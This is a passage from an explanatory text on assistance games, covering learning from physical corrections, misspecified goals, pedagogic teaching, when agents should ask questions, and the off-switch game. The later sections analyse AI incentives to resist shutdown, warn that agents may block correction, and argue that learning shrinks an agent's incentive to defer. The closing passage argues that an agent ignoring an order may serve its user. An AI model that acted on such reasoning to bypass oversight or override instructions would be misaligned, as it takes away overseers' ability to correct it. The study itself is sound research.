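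Φ gives the total of each feature along a path, and α controls how much one push changes the weights. For example, suppose the weight on distance from the person is 1.0 and α is 0.1. If the planned path has a total distance of 4 and the bent path has 6, the new weight is 1.0 + 0.1 × (6 − 4) = 1.2. The robot will keep farther from the person for the rest of the task, even after she lets go.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the Boltzmann model, but the robot keeps only its best estimate of θ rather than a full belief over θ. It therefore has no measure of its uncertainty, and it never acts just to gather information.

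Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, took part in a test of the method. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high, or moved it over a laptop. Participants pushed the arm to correct it under two conditions. In one, it learned from their pushes; in the other, it gave way but always returned to its path. When the arm learned, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 when it did not learn.

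Participants did not find the learning arm more predictable, though. One said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode". People could see that its behaviour had changed but could not tell what it had learned.

The study shows that learning from pushes is much better than ignoring them, but ignoring them is a weak baseline. The study is weaker evidence that this particular rule is a good way to learn. The researchers chose the goal for each task and showed it to the participants, and the robot considered only speed and the one feature that needed correcting. With more features, the robot would have to work out which of them the person meant to change, as Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also treats successive pushes as independent, an assumption that failed in the grocery-bag experiment.

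### When no available goal explains the correction

A more serious problem arises when the person cares about something the agent can't represent. Suppose the manager deletes a paragraph because it mentions a colleague's salary. An agent that considers only the goals "short" and "thorough" will become more confident that she wants a short report. The agent can't detect this mistake from the probabilities Bayes' rule gives it, because they always add up to 1, even when every goal it considers explains her action badly.

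Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with the same kind of robot arm. In their example, a person pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm a little closer to the table, which the robot does measure, so it learns to stay near the table.

Their solution uses the fact that people try not to waste effort. If the person had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. A hard sideways push that lowers it slightly is an inefficient way to get that result, so she probably wanted something else. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount and compares it with the actual push:

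β̂ = k / (2 · (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest sufficient push‖²))

k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and the double bars stand for the size of a push. Suppose k is 7 and the squared size of the actual push is 10. Then β̂ is 3.5 if the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, but only 0.5 if it has a squared size of 3. β̂ estimates the same rationality parameter as before, but a low value no longer has to mean that the person is careless, because she may be acting sensibly for a reason outside the robot's model.

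The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned something it knows about, using data from pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies the usual update by a weight based on that probability. The robot learns as much as Bajcsy and colleagues' robot would if the push was certainly relevant, and keeps its old estimate if the push was certainly irrelevant.

To test the estimate, the researchers asked twelve people to push the arm once to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017) and close to 0 when it did not. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned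 from every push would have learned things the person did not mean to teach it.

In a second study, twelve people corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from its model. In those two tasks, the cautious robot ended up closer to the desired path than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. The other two tasks showed no detectable difference, but the study may have been too small to reveal a modest disadvantage of caution.

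The method keeps the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't know what the person wanted, so she may have to make the same correction next time. Bobu and colleagues say that the robot would ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but they note that a single correction provides very little data for this.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), from the same group, extends the idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, so it can detect when every goal fits badly. It might then stop and ask during joint work, or discard the correction and carry on during a routine task near someone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) relies on the same idea. It excludes very unlikely actions, such as placing a block far from the structure,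 because a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

The extension also showed how the confidence estimate can fail. Twelve people showed the robot arm how to keep a cup away from their bodies, and the robot again lacked the relevant feature. Some of their routes also stayed far from a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of these routes, it inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. From a route that ignored the laptop, its confidence was low, as it should have been. With all twelve demonstrations combined, its confidence was also low, although the laptop explanation was still slightly favored.

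Low confidence can also be misleading. When participants were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once. The robot therefore treated a natural movement as a poor one and, although it had the right feature, was unsure of the goal after a single demonstration. It identified the goal only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

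Giving the agent a larger set of possible goals makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but it also makes it easier for a wrong goal to explain any single correction. Bobu and colleagues expect that an agent with a rich model would need much more human input to notice that the right goal is missing, since each correction might fit some goal even when no goal fits them all. An agent that runs on a language model is especially prone to this because it can find a plausible reason for almost any edit. If the manager deletes the paragraph about the salary, "she wants it shorter" will sound convincing until she leaves a much longer paragraph untouched.

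## How people teach through their actions and how the agent reads them

An agent that applies Bayes' rule with a fixed model of human choice assumes that people make each correction only for its immediate effect. But a person who knows that the agent is learning may choose a less convenient action because it is clearer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show when the added clarity is worth the inconvenience.

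### Paperclips and staples

A human and an agent make staples and paperclips. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The agent then works alone and makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number from 0 to 1. At the start, the agent considers every value of θ equally likely.

This is an *apprenticeship* game, which has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the agent acts without the human. Once deployment begins, the agent gets no more evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is then to act as though θ equaled the mean of its belief.

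Suppose the human is the expert that IRL assumes, who always takes the most valuable action available now. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. Making one of each is equally good only if θ is exactly 0.5.

An agent that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, because their expected value is 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. Likewise, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes the mixed batch, which is then worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

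Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. Her three options work out as follows:

| She makes | Value at once | The agent then makes | Value of the agent's batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 at once but gains 4.1 later. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips leads to 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554).

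The agent has no reason to change its policy in response. One of each now indicates that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5, so the mixed batch is still best. Each player's policy is then a best response to the other's.

The example proves the paper's Theorem 3, which states that in some apprenticeship games the human's best response to an agent that uses IRL is not the expert behaviour that IRL assumes. One example is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show how common such games are or how much teaching helps in them. In this game the average benefit is small, because only a human who is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples gains anything by teaching. Over all values of θ, the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

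Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the agent learn quickly rather than ones that maximise reward. This prediction needs to be tested with human users.

### A simulated teacher

A simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues indicates how much a good teacher could achieve. In it, a human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of a game, then the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward for being in a square depends on the square's distance from several known points, and θ determines how attractive or unattractive each point is.

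An expert demonstration goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is and little else. An *instructive* demonstration might visit two good areas, although it earns less reward on the way. To produce one, the simulated teacher picks the path τ that maximises:

φ(τ)·θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the path earns. φ_θ is the total the robot would expect, on average, from someone with goal θ. The second term penalises a path that would give the robot a false impression, and η controls how much reward the teacher will give up to avoid this. The rule suits a robot that tries to reproduce the feature totals it has observed.

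The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen values of θ, with either 3 or 10 features. Their main measure was *regret*, here the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the goal (p < 0.0001 on all three measures). The advantage in accuracy was larger with 3 features, probably because there was less to teach.

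This simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn, and the researchers had tuned η before the game began. An ordinary user may therefore gain much less than the teacher did in this experiment.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumes the human moves at random learns nothing from her path. At the other extreme, a robot that assumes she always takes the best path can't distinguish between goals that share the same best path. If the robot allows for some error, different goals make different sets of paths likely, so she can choose a path that helps the robot tell which goal she means.

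### Showing and doing

Someone cooking chicken for dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure he sees her do it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) uses this example to introduce two experiments on how people change their behaviour when they teach.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some only had to reach the goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but people who were showing it to a partner still tended to choose routes that made the other goals look unlikely. They took such a route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

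People had more to teach in the second experiment. The grid contained white tiles, which were always safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of those three colours was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The researchers told 58 people which colours were safe, and told some of them that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid.

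People who were only playing took short routes to the goal. Those with an audience went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes walked back and forth between safe tiles. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only playing. Ho and colleagues found no difference in the points the two groups won, so teaching did little to lower people's scores in this task.

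A standard IRL algorithm also recovered the true reward more accurately from the routes of people who were showing the task than from the routes of people who were only doing it. The algorithm treated both groups as doing the task, so an agent can benefit from teaching even if it does not model the person as a teacher.

These participants taught because the researchers asked them to, and they believed their pupil was a person. A pilot study by Malik and colleagues offers a little evidence about machine pupils. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with the "student" robot and the "observer" robot. One said that with either robot she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

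### When the agent expects teaching

If people choose actions to be informative, an agent that knows this can learn more from them. Listeners do something similar with language. When a colleague says "We are not in the office on Mondays", most people infer that the office is open for the rest of the week. Linguists call this interpretation *pragmatic*. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) found in simulations that learners learned much better from a pragmatic speaker if they modelled the speaker's intentions.

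A *pedagogic* human chooses her actions partly to inform the agent, and a *pragmatic* agent assumes that she does. A *literal* human acts as she would if the agent had nothing to learn, and a literal agent assumes that she acts this way.

Malik and colleagues describe a case from their cooking game in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and the agent begins by preparing meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because both recipes use bread and preparing it might mislead the agent. Although waiting doesn't help make the sandwich, the agent can infer that she wants one, because she would have started on the tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

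This kind of reasoning could go on forever. The human has to predict what the agent will believe, the agent has to predict what she predicts, and so on. The optimal policy pair in the original theory avoids the problem by assuming that the players coordinated perfectly beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, instead look for a *fixed point*, where the human's policy and the agent's interpretation of it are consistent with each other. In simplified form, it has to satisfy two equations:

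P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β · Q(a, b; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | θ, b) · b(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first equation is the Boltzmann model, except that the value Q of an action now includes how useful the agent will be after it has seen the action. The second is Bayes' rule. Q depends on the new belief b′ because a better-informed agent helps more, and b′ depends on Q through the first equation. When both equations hold, the players are in a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*. Fisac and colleagues compute this equilibrium by working backwards from the last step of the game.

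In one example, the human wants soup, but the agent initially believes that she wants salad. Both recipes use tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits, and a literal agent and a pragmatic agent interpret this same action differently. The literal agent doesn't revise its belief enough and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic agent reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, so it makes the soup.

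Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the team would make the right dish when there were four possible recipes:

| How rational the human is | Literal human and literal agent | Pedagogic human and pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large except when the human makes many errors, but both players change between the columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the agent's interpretation. The simulated human also behaves exactly as the agent expects. A real person might not. For example, she might be following a different equilibrium, since a game can have several.

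### Redirecting an agent with one block

A fixed point can take a long time to compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which one round of mutual reasoning is enough, and uses the block-building task to show how this works. Call the shape with both remaining blocks at the side A, and the one with a block at the side and a block on top B. The team earns 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one, which gives these payoffs:

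| | Goal A, agent's block at the side | Goal A, agent's block on top | Goal B, agent's block at the side | Goal B, agent's block on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's block at the side | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Human's block on top | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Let b be the probability the agent gives to shape A before the human moves. A literal agent's belief in A can rise to at most 2b/(1 + b), so if b is below 1/3, the agent completes B whatever the human does. Lazarski and Fisac call such an agent *incorrigible* in the short term.

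Working through four levels of reasoning removes the limit. The levels are labelled H for the human and R for the agent, or robot.

1. **H0** acts as though she were alone. If she wants A, she puts her block at the side. If she wants B, she is equally likely to choose either position.
2. **R1** is a literal agent that assumes the human is H0. After a block at the side, it gives A a probability of 1/3 and expects 1.33 points from the top and 0.67 from the side. After a block on top, it is sure that she wants B and expects 2 points from the side and 0 from the top. It usually picks the better option but sometimes errs. If its own β is 1, it puts its block at the side 34% of the time in the first case and on top 12% of the time in the second.
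3. **H2** is a pedagogic human who predicts how R1 will respond. If she wants A, a block at the side earns 0.68 points on average and a block on top loses 0.24. If she wants B, the side earns 1.32 and the top earns 1.76. She therefore uses the side for A and the top for B.
4. **R3** is a pragmatic agent that assumes the human is H2. It interprets a block at the side as a request for A, puts its own block at the side, and completes A.

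The decisive change at the third level is that H2 prefers the top position when she wants B, whereas H0 had no preference, because the top leaves R1 in no doubt about her goal. The agent can then take a block at the side to mean that she wants A, however unlikely it thought A was at the start.

The argument works only if R1 sometimes makes mistakes. With b at 0.2, an R1 that never erred would complete B whatever the human did, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one position over the other. Lazarski and Fisac therefore keep R1 slightly unreliable in the agent's reasoning, even though the real agent always takes its best action. As they make R1 more reliable, the difference that H2 responds to shrinks exponentially, and the human must be more careful to act on it.

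The ceiling disappears only if the human is perfectly rational. With b at 0.2 and R1 as above, their formulas give R3 a 71% belief in A after a block at the side if R3 assumes the human's β is 5. If R3 assumes a β of 1, its belief in A is only 31%, so it would still complete B.

The paper's main theorem states that R3 and H2 are an optimal pair for the whole game, not only for the next step, under these conditions:

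- For every possible goal, H2 has a best action, and none of her best actions for one goal is also best for another.
- The signal costs nothing. After it, the agent's best reply must lead to the same total reward as if the agent had known the goal from the start.
- Both players are perfectly rational in the limit.

The proof is short because no pair of players can do better than a pair in which the agent already knows the goal. The block game meets the conditions, since either signal followed by the right reply earns the maximum of 2 points. The paperclip game doesn't meet them, because the human has only three actions for infinitely many possible values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the clearer action earns her 0.02 less. A manager who deletes a paragraph she likes just to make a point about length also gives up something she values to send a signal.

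Lazarski and Fisac tested their method without human participants, by calculating the agent's beliefs in this one example, which has two goals and two actions. They did not cover games in which one action is best for several goals, which they leave to future work.

### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic agent can go wrong if the person it works with isn't trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that knows it may use the pavement and watches someone walk to a destination to learn whether it may also cross the grass. A pedagogic human who doesn't mind people walking on the grass would walk on it to show this, while a literal one would be equally likely to take either route.

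Suppose the robot is 50% sure that the grass is off limits, and then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot becomes 67% sure and a pragmatic one becomes certain. That certainty is unjustified if she wasn't teaching, but if she was, the literal robot has learned too little.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is at least as costly in any game where the two players share a reward. They rank the four possible teams from best to worst, with ties allowed:

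1. Pragmatic agent and pedagogic human
2. Literal agent and pedagogic human
3. Literal agent and literal human
4. Pragmatic agent and literal human

A pedagogic human with a pragmatic agent does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal agent, because a pragmatic agent is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. A pedagogic human with a literal agent does at least as well as a literal human with a literal agent, because the pedagogic human chose her policy to improve on the literal one when working with a literal agent. A literal human with a literal agent does at least as well as a literal human with a pragmatic agent, because a literal agent is the best response to a literal human.

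The block game shows how this can work out. With b at 0.2 and perfectly rational players, and assuming that 20% of people really do want shape A, the chances of building the right shape are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic agent | 60% | 100% |

The literal agent always builds B, which is what 80% of people want. The pragmatic agent builds whatever a pedagogic human wants. But a literal human who wants B puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic agent then builds A. If half of the people are pedagogic, the two agents do equally well. If b is above 1/3, both agents respond the same way to each move, so it doesn't matter which agent the human has.

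The ranking doesn't determine how large the differences are. In Malik and colleagues' cooking simulation, a rational human who worked as though she were alone succeeded 74% of the time with an agent that expected teaching and 70% with one that expected her actual behaviour. The second agent should have done at least as well, so its lower score is probably due to chance, but the results suggest that expecting too much teaching did little harm in that game.

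Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on real behaviour by measuring how often each kind of agent identified the right reward from the routes in the coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicts, a pragmatic agent paired with people who were only doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal agent paired with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the literal agent was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic agent, contrary to the theory. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the pragmatic agent showed no advantage.

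This was not because the pragmatic agent had an obviously poor model of teaching. The model used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's demonstrations best, and the pragmatic agent did better than the literal one when simulated teachers followed the model exactly. Real teachers were less consistent. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, whereas the literal model fit better for 89.7% of those who were not.

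When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% of the teachers were pedagogic, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. The pragmatic agent was still more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of the result. People must also have deviated from the model in other ways that the researchers did not identify.

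Giving the agent a model that predicts people's behaviour better does not always help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which each person mixes literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the demonstrations far better, but the agent inferred the goal no more accurately. They also show that better prediction can come with worse inference.

The paper's example also works with edits to a report. Suppose three readers want a short report, and two of them delete the sources while the third trims a table. Six others want a thorough report, and two of them trim the table while four add a paragraph. Two models both correctly predict that a third of the short-report readers will trim the table. For the thorough-report readers, one model correctly predicts a third and the other wrongly predicts two thirds. If the agent starts at 50% for each goal and sees someone trim the table,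 the accurate model leaves it at 50%, while the inaccurate one makes it 67% sure that this person wants a thorough report. The inaccurate model gives the better answer, because two of the three people who trimmed the table wanted a thorough report. Its error happens to compensate for the agent's starting belief, which was too low for "thorough" because six of the nine readers had that goal.

Agents that run on language models may lean towards pragmatic interpretation without being designed to. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three models incomplete instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. The models used context to fill the gaps in 89% to 98% of cases with Pia, but doing the same with Lisa often led to errors. Even when feedback suggested that the contextual reading was probably wrong, Claude kept to it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.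 The test concerned words rather than demonstrations, but an agent that looks for hidden meaning in a literal user's edits could make the same kind of error.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) answer the objection by arguing that a pragmatic agent responds more to what the human does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, regardless of how accurate its model of her is. They also argue that this reduces the overconfidence of literal agents. The block game supports the point about control, because when b is 0.2 the human can get either shape from a pragmatic agent but only B from a literal one.

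But this doesn't refute Milli and Dragan, who are concerned with the results people get when they behave as they normally do. A literal human has more control with the pragmatic agent and still gets the wrong shape more often, because she doesn't know that putting her block at the side is a signal. The reply is more convincing when someone uses the same agent repeatedly and can learn how it interprets her. It also isn't supported by any data from people, whereas the objection has some.

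Milli and Dragan suggest that building simple agents that people find easy to teach may be better than making agents more pragmatic. This fits the finding that a standard IRL algorithm learned more from people who were showing. In the block game, though, better teaching can't help a literal agent when b is below 1/3, because neither of the human's two moves changes what the agent builds.

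## When the agent should act, ask or accept being stopped

An agent with a belief about the goal can act on its best guess, ask the human, or let her stop it. These are all moves in the same game, so the agent can compare them by expected value, which is each choice's reward averaged over the possible goals, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each goal is.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the manager wants a short report. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the right kind of draft is worth 10 to her and the wrong kind is worth 2, because she has to rework it. If the agent writes a short draft straight away, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks first and she answers correctly, the value is 10. Her answer is therefore worth 2.4, and the agent should ask if the interruption would lose her less than that. At 95% confidence, guessing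 has an expected value of 9.6, so her answer is worth only 0.4.

An answer has no value to the agent if it can't change what the agent does. For example, the agent may not know whether the manager will show the cost table to her finance director, but if it would include the table either way, it has no reason to ask.

Sometimes the agent can learn what a person wants by waiting. Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that can make someone's morning drink. She prefers either tea or coffee, and the robot considers both equally likely. Her preferred drink is worth 1 and the other 0, and she loses 0.1 if she makes it herself. The robot can't tell how much she enjoys a drink, so if it picks one and makes it every day, she gets 0.5 a day on average and the robot never learns which she prefers. If it never helps, she gets 0.9 a day.

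The robot does best to let her make her own drink on the first day and make her the same drink from then on. Over 15 days, guessing earns 7.5 on average, never helping earns 13.5, and waiting one day before helping earns 14.9. The plan depends on her already knowing which drink she likes.

### Learning while working

Many training methods separate learning from acting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, developers collect people's judgements of the model's output, fit a reward to those judgements, and train the model to maximise it. The paperclip game had a similar division.

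*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues against separating reward learning from action selection. As *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) summarises the argument, an assistance game combines the two in a single policy, so useful behaviour such as teaching and active learning can emerge without a designer adding it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also favours assistance games over RLHF because these games model both the interaction and the assistant's uncertainty about the goal.

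An agent that can ask questions while it works can skip those that turn out not to matter. If it has to finish learning before it starts work, it must ask about everything that might matter. In the office example, suppose one of the three sites has no parking, and the agent doesn't know whether the manager minds. There is also a 40% chance that another company has already rented the site. If each question takes 1 unit of the manager's time, asking in advance always takes 1 unit. An agent that can ask at any point will first check whether the site is still available and ask only if it is, which takes 0.6 units on average.

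While the agent waits for an answer, it can collect the rents and build the cost table, which both kinds of reader want. It can also choose work that is easy to change later. It can expand a one-paragraph description of each site into a page if she turns out to want a thorough report, but if it has thrown away its notes to save space, it will have to do the research again.

An agent that separates learning from working has no reason to do any of this, because it isn't working in the first phase and has nothing more to learn in the second. But combining them makes planning harder, since the agent has to consider how each action will affect what it knows later.

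### Acting before the goal is known

Sometimes an agent has to start work when it can't ask about its goal or learn it by watching. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) covers an assistance game in which the human reveals the whole goal at a random time and the agent learns nothing about it before then. They compare the agent to an Uber driver between customers, who should wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

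The value of the agent's policy in this game is provably the reward it can expect before it learns the goal, averaged over all the goals it considers possible, plus its ability, at the moment it learns the goal, to pursue whichever goal that turns out to be.

The result is simpler if the agent has the same chance p of learning the goal at every step. It can then plan as though it had an ordinary, known reward:

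R′(s) = (1 − p) · average R(s) + p · average V*(s)

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent could get from s onwards if it knew the goal, and both averages are over the possible goals. The agent also discounts the future more heavily, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. This turns a POMDP into an MDP, which is much easier to solve.

For example, suppose the agent can delete its notes or keep them. Deleting them tidies the folder and gives an average reward of 2 now and an average V* of 10. Keeping them gives an average reward of 1 now and an average V* of 20. If p is 0.01, deleting scores 2.08 on this formula and keeping scores 1.19. If p is 0.2, deleting scores 3.6 and keeping scores 4.8. The scores are equal when p is 1/11, so the notes are worth keeping if the agent expects to learn the goal in fewer than 11 steps.

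Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent on its way to a target could push a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck for good. In the other, the agent could bump into a person walking back and forth. An ordinary agent maximised the reward for reaching the target. A cautious agent was also penalised whenever an action changed its ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals. The researchers scored each agent as though it had learned the true goal at step 10.

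When the true goal included a penalty for the side effect, the cautious agent scored 472 points higher in the crate world and 495 points higher in the world with the person. When the researchers reversed that goal, so that causing the side effect was good, the cautious agent scored only 2 and 20 points lower. Across 1,000 random goals, it did better on 78% in the crate world but on only 49% in the world with the person, and the researchers don't know why the two differ.

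In this model the goal always arrives on schedule, and the agent cannot delay it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may keep its options open by preventing them from correcting it, since being switched off removes nearly all of its options. Whether an agent has a reason to accept being stopped is therefore a separate problem.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this problem to a single decision. The agent is considering an action whose value the human knows and the agent doesn't. It has three options:

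- Act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the agent off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the agent could email the landlord to say that the company is leaving. The email is worth +10 if the manager has decided to move and −20 if she hasn't, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she has. Sending the email has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and not sending it is worth 0. If the agent defers to a manager who never makes a mistake, she allows the email if she has decided to move and stops it if she hasn't, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

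The *incentive to defer* is the difference between deferring and the best alternative, which is 6 here. For a human who always decides correctly, it equals the smaller of two quantities:

- the average gain from good actions, which the agent would lose by stopping (0.6 × 10 = 6)
- the average loss from bad actions, which it would suffer by acting (0.4 × 20 = 8)

Neither quantity can be negative, and both are positive whenever the agent thinks the action might be good and might be bad. This is the paper's first theorem, that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the agent has any real doubt. The agent learns from her decision whether the action is good before taking it. If she presses the switch, the agent avoids doing something she didn't want.

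The argument fails if the agent treats the human's decision as random. If she decided whether to allow the email by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is worse than stopping. An agent has a reason to accept a human's decision only if that decision carries information, which is why being switched off by a person differs from losing power to a lightning strike.

Real people carry some information and also make mistakes. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the email is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

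0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This is still better than stopping as long as e is below about 0.43, so an agent this uncertain should defer even to a rather careless manager.

### Why learning weakens the incentive

Now suppose that the agent has worked with the manager for months and is 95% sure that she has decided to move. Acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Deferring is better only if e is below 1/10.5, or about 0.095. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

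| Probability that the email is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Incentive to defer | Highest error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

Successful learning therefore shrinks the agent's incentive to defer, though not at every step. The incentive peaks at 6.67, when the probability is two thirds and acting and stopping are equally good, and approaches zero as the agent becomes sure either way. An agent that is certain of the goal will defer only to a human who never errs, which is a corollary in the paper.

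These figures also assume that the manager loses nothing when the agent asks her. If she loses 0.5 each time she decides, then at 99% the agent should act without her, even if she is infallible. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if the human loses nothing by giving feedback.

A constant error rate is a simplification, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. The Boltzmann model allows for this. With the rationality parameter β at 0.1, the manager would wrongly stop a good email 27% of the time but wrongly allow a bad one 12%. Deferring to her is worth 3.4 when the agent is 60% sure, which beats stopping. When the agent is 95% sure, deferring is worth 6.8, less than the 8.5 from acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game in a more general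 form that doesn't require errors to follow this pattern.

For an agent whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive exactly:

incentive = σ² · (average slope) − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how much more likely the human is to allow the action when its value rises slightly, so it measures how closely her decisions follow what she wants. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. Learning reduces σ², which shrinks the term that favours deferring, but the second term doesn't vanish if the human makes mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

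In simulations, making the agent less certain than its evidence justified strengthened its incentive to accept being stopped. It also made the agent less useful, because an agent that doubts everything can't tell which action is worth proposing. The value of the game was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence, and artificial doubt lowered that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

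The agent's incentive to defer returns when it faces something new. After months of editing, it may be 95% sure how long the human wants reports to be but only 60% sure what they want in emails to landlords. So it first loses its reason to defer on familiar decisions, where its record gives some grounds for confidence. This is reassuring if that confidence is justified.

### Refusals that serve the human

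An agent that ignores an order may be doing what the human wants. Suppose the manager, reading from an old printout, tells the agent to delete section 3. In the current draft, section 3 is the cost table, which she has kept every time. An agent that knows her well would leave the table in, and she would be glad.

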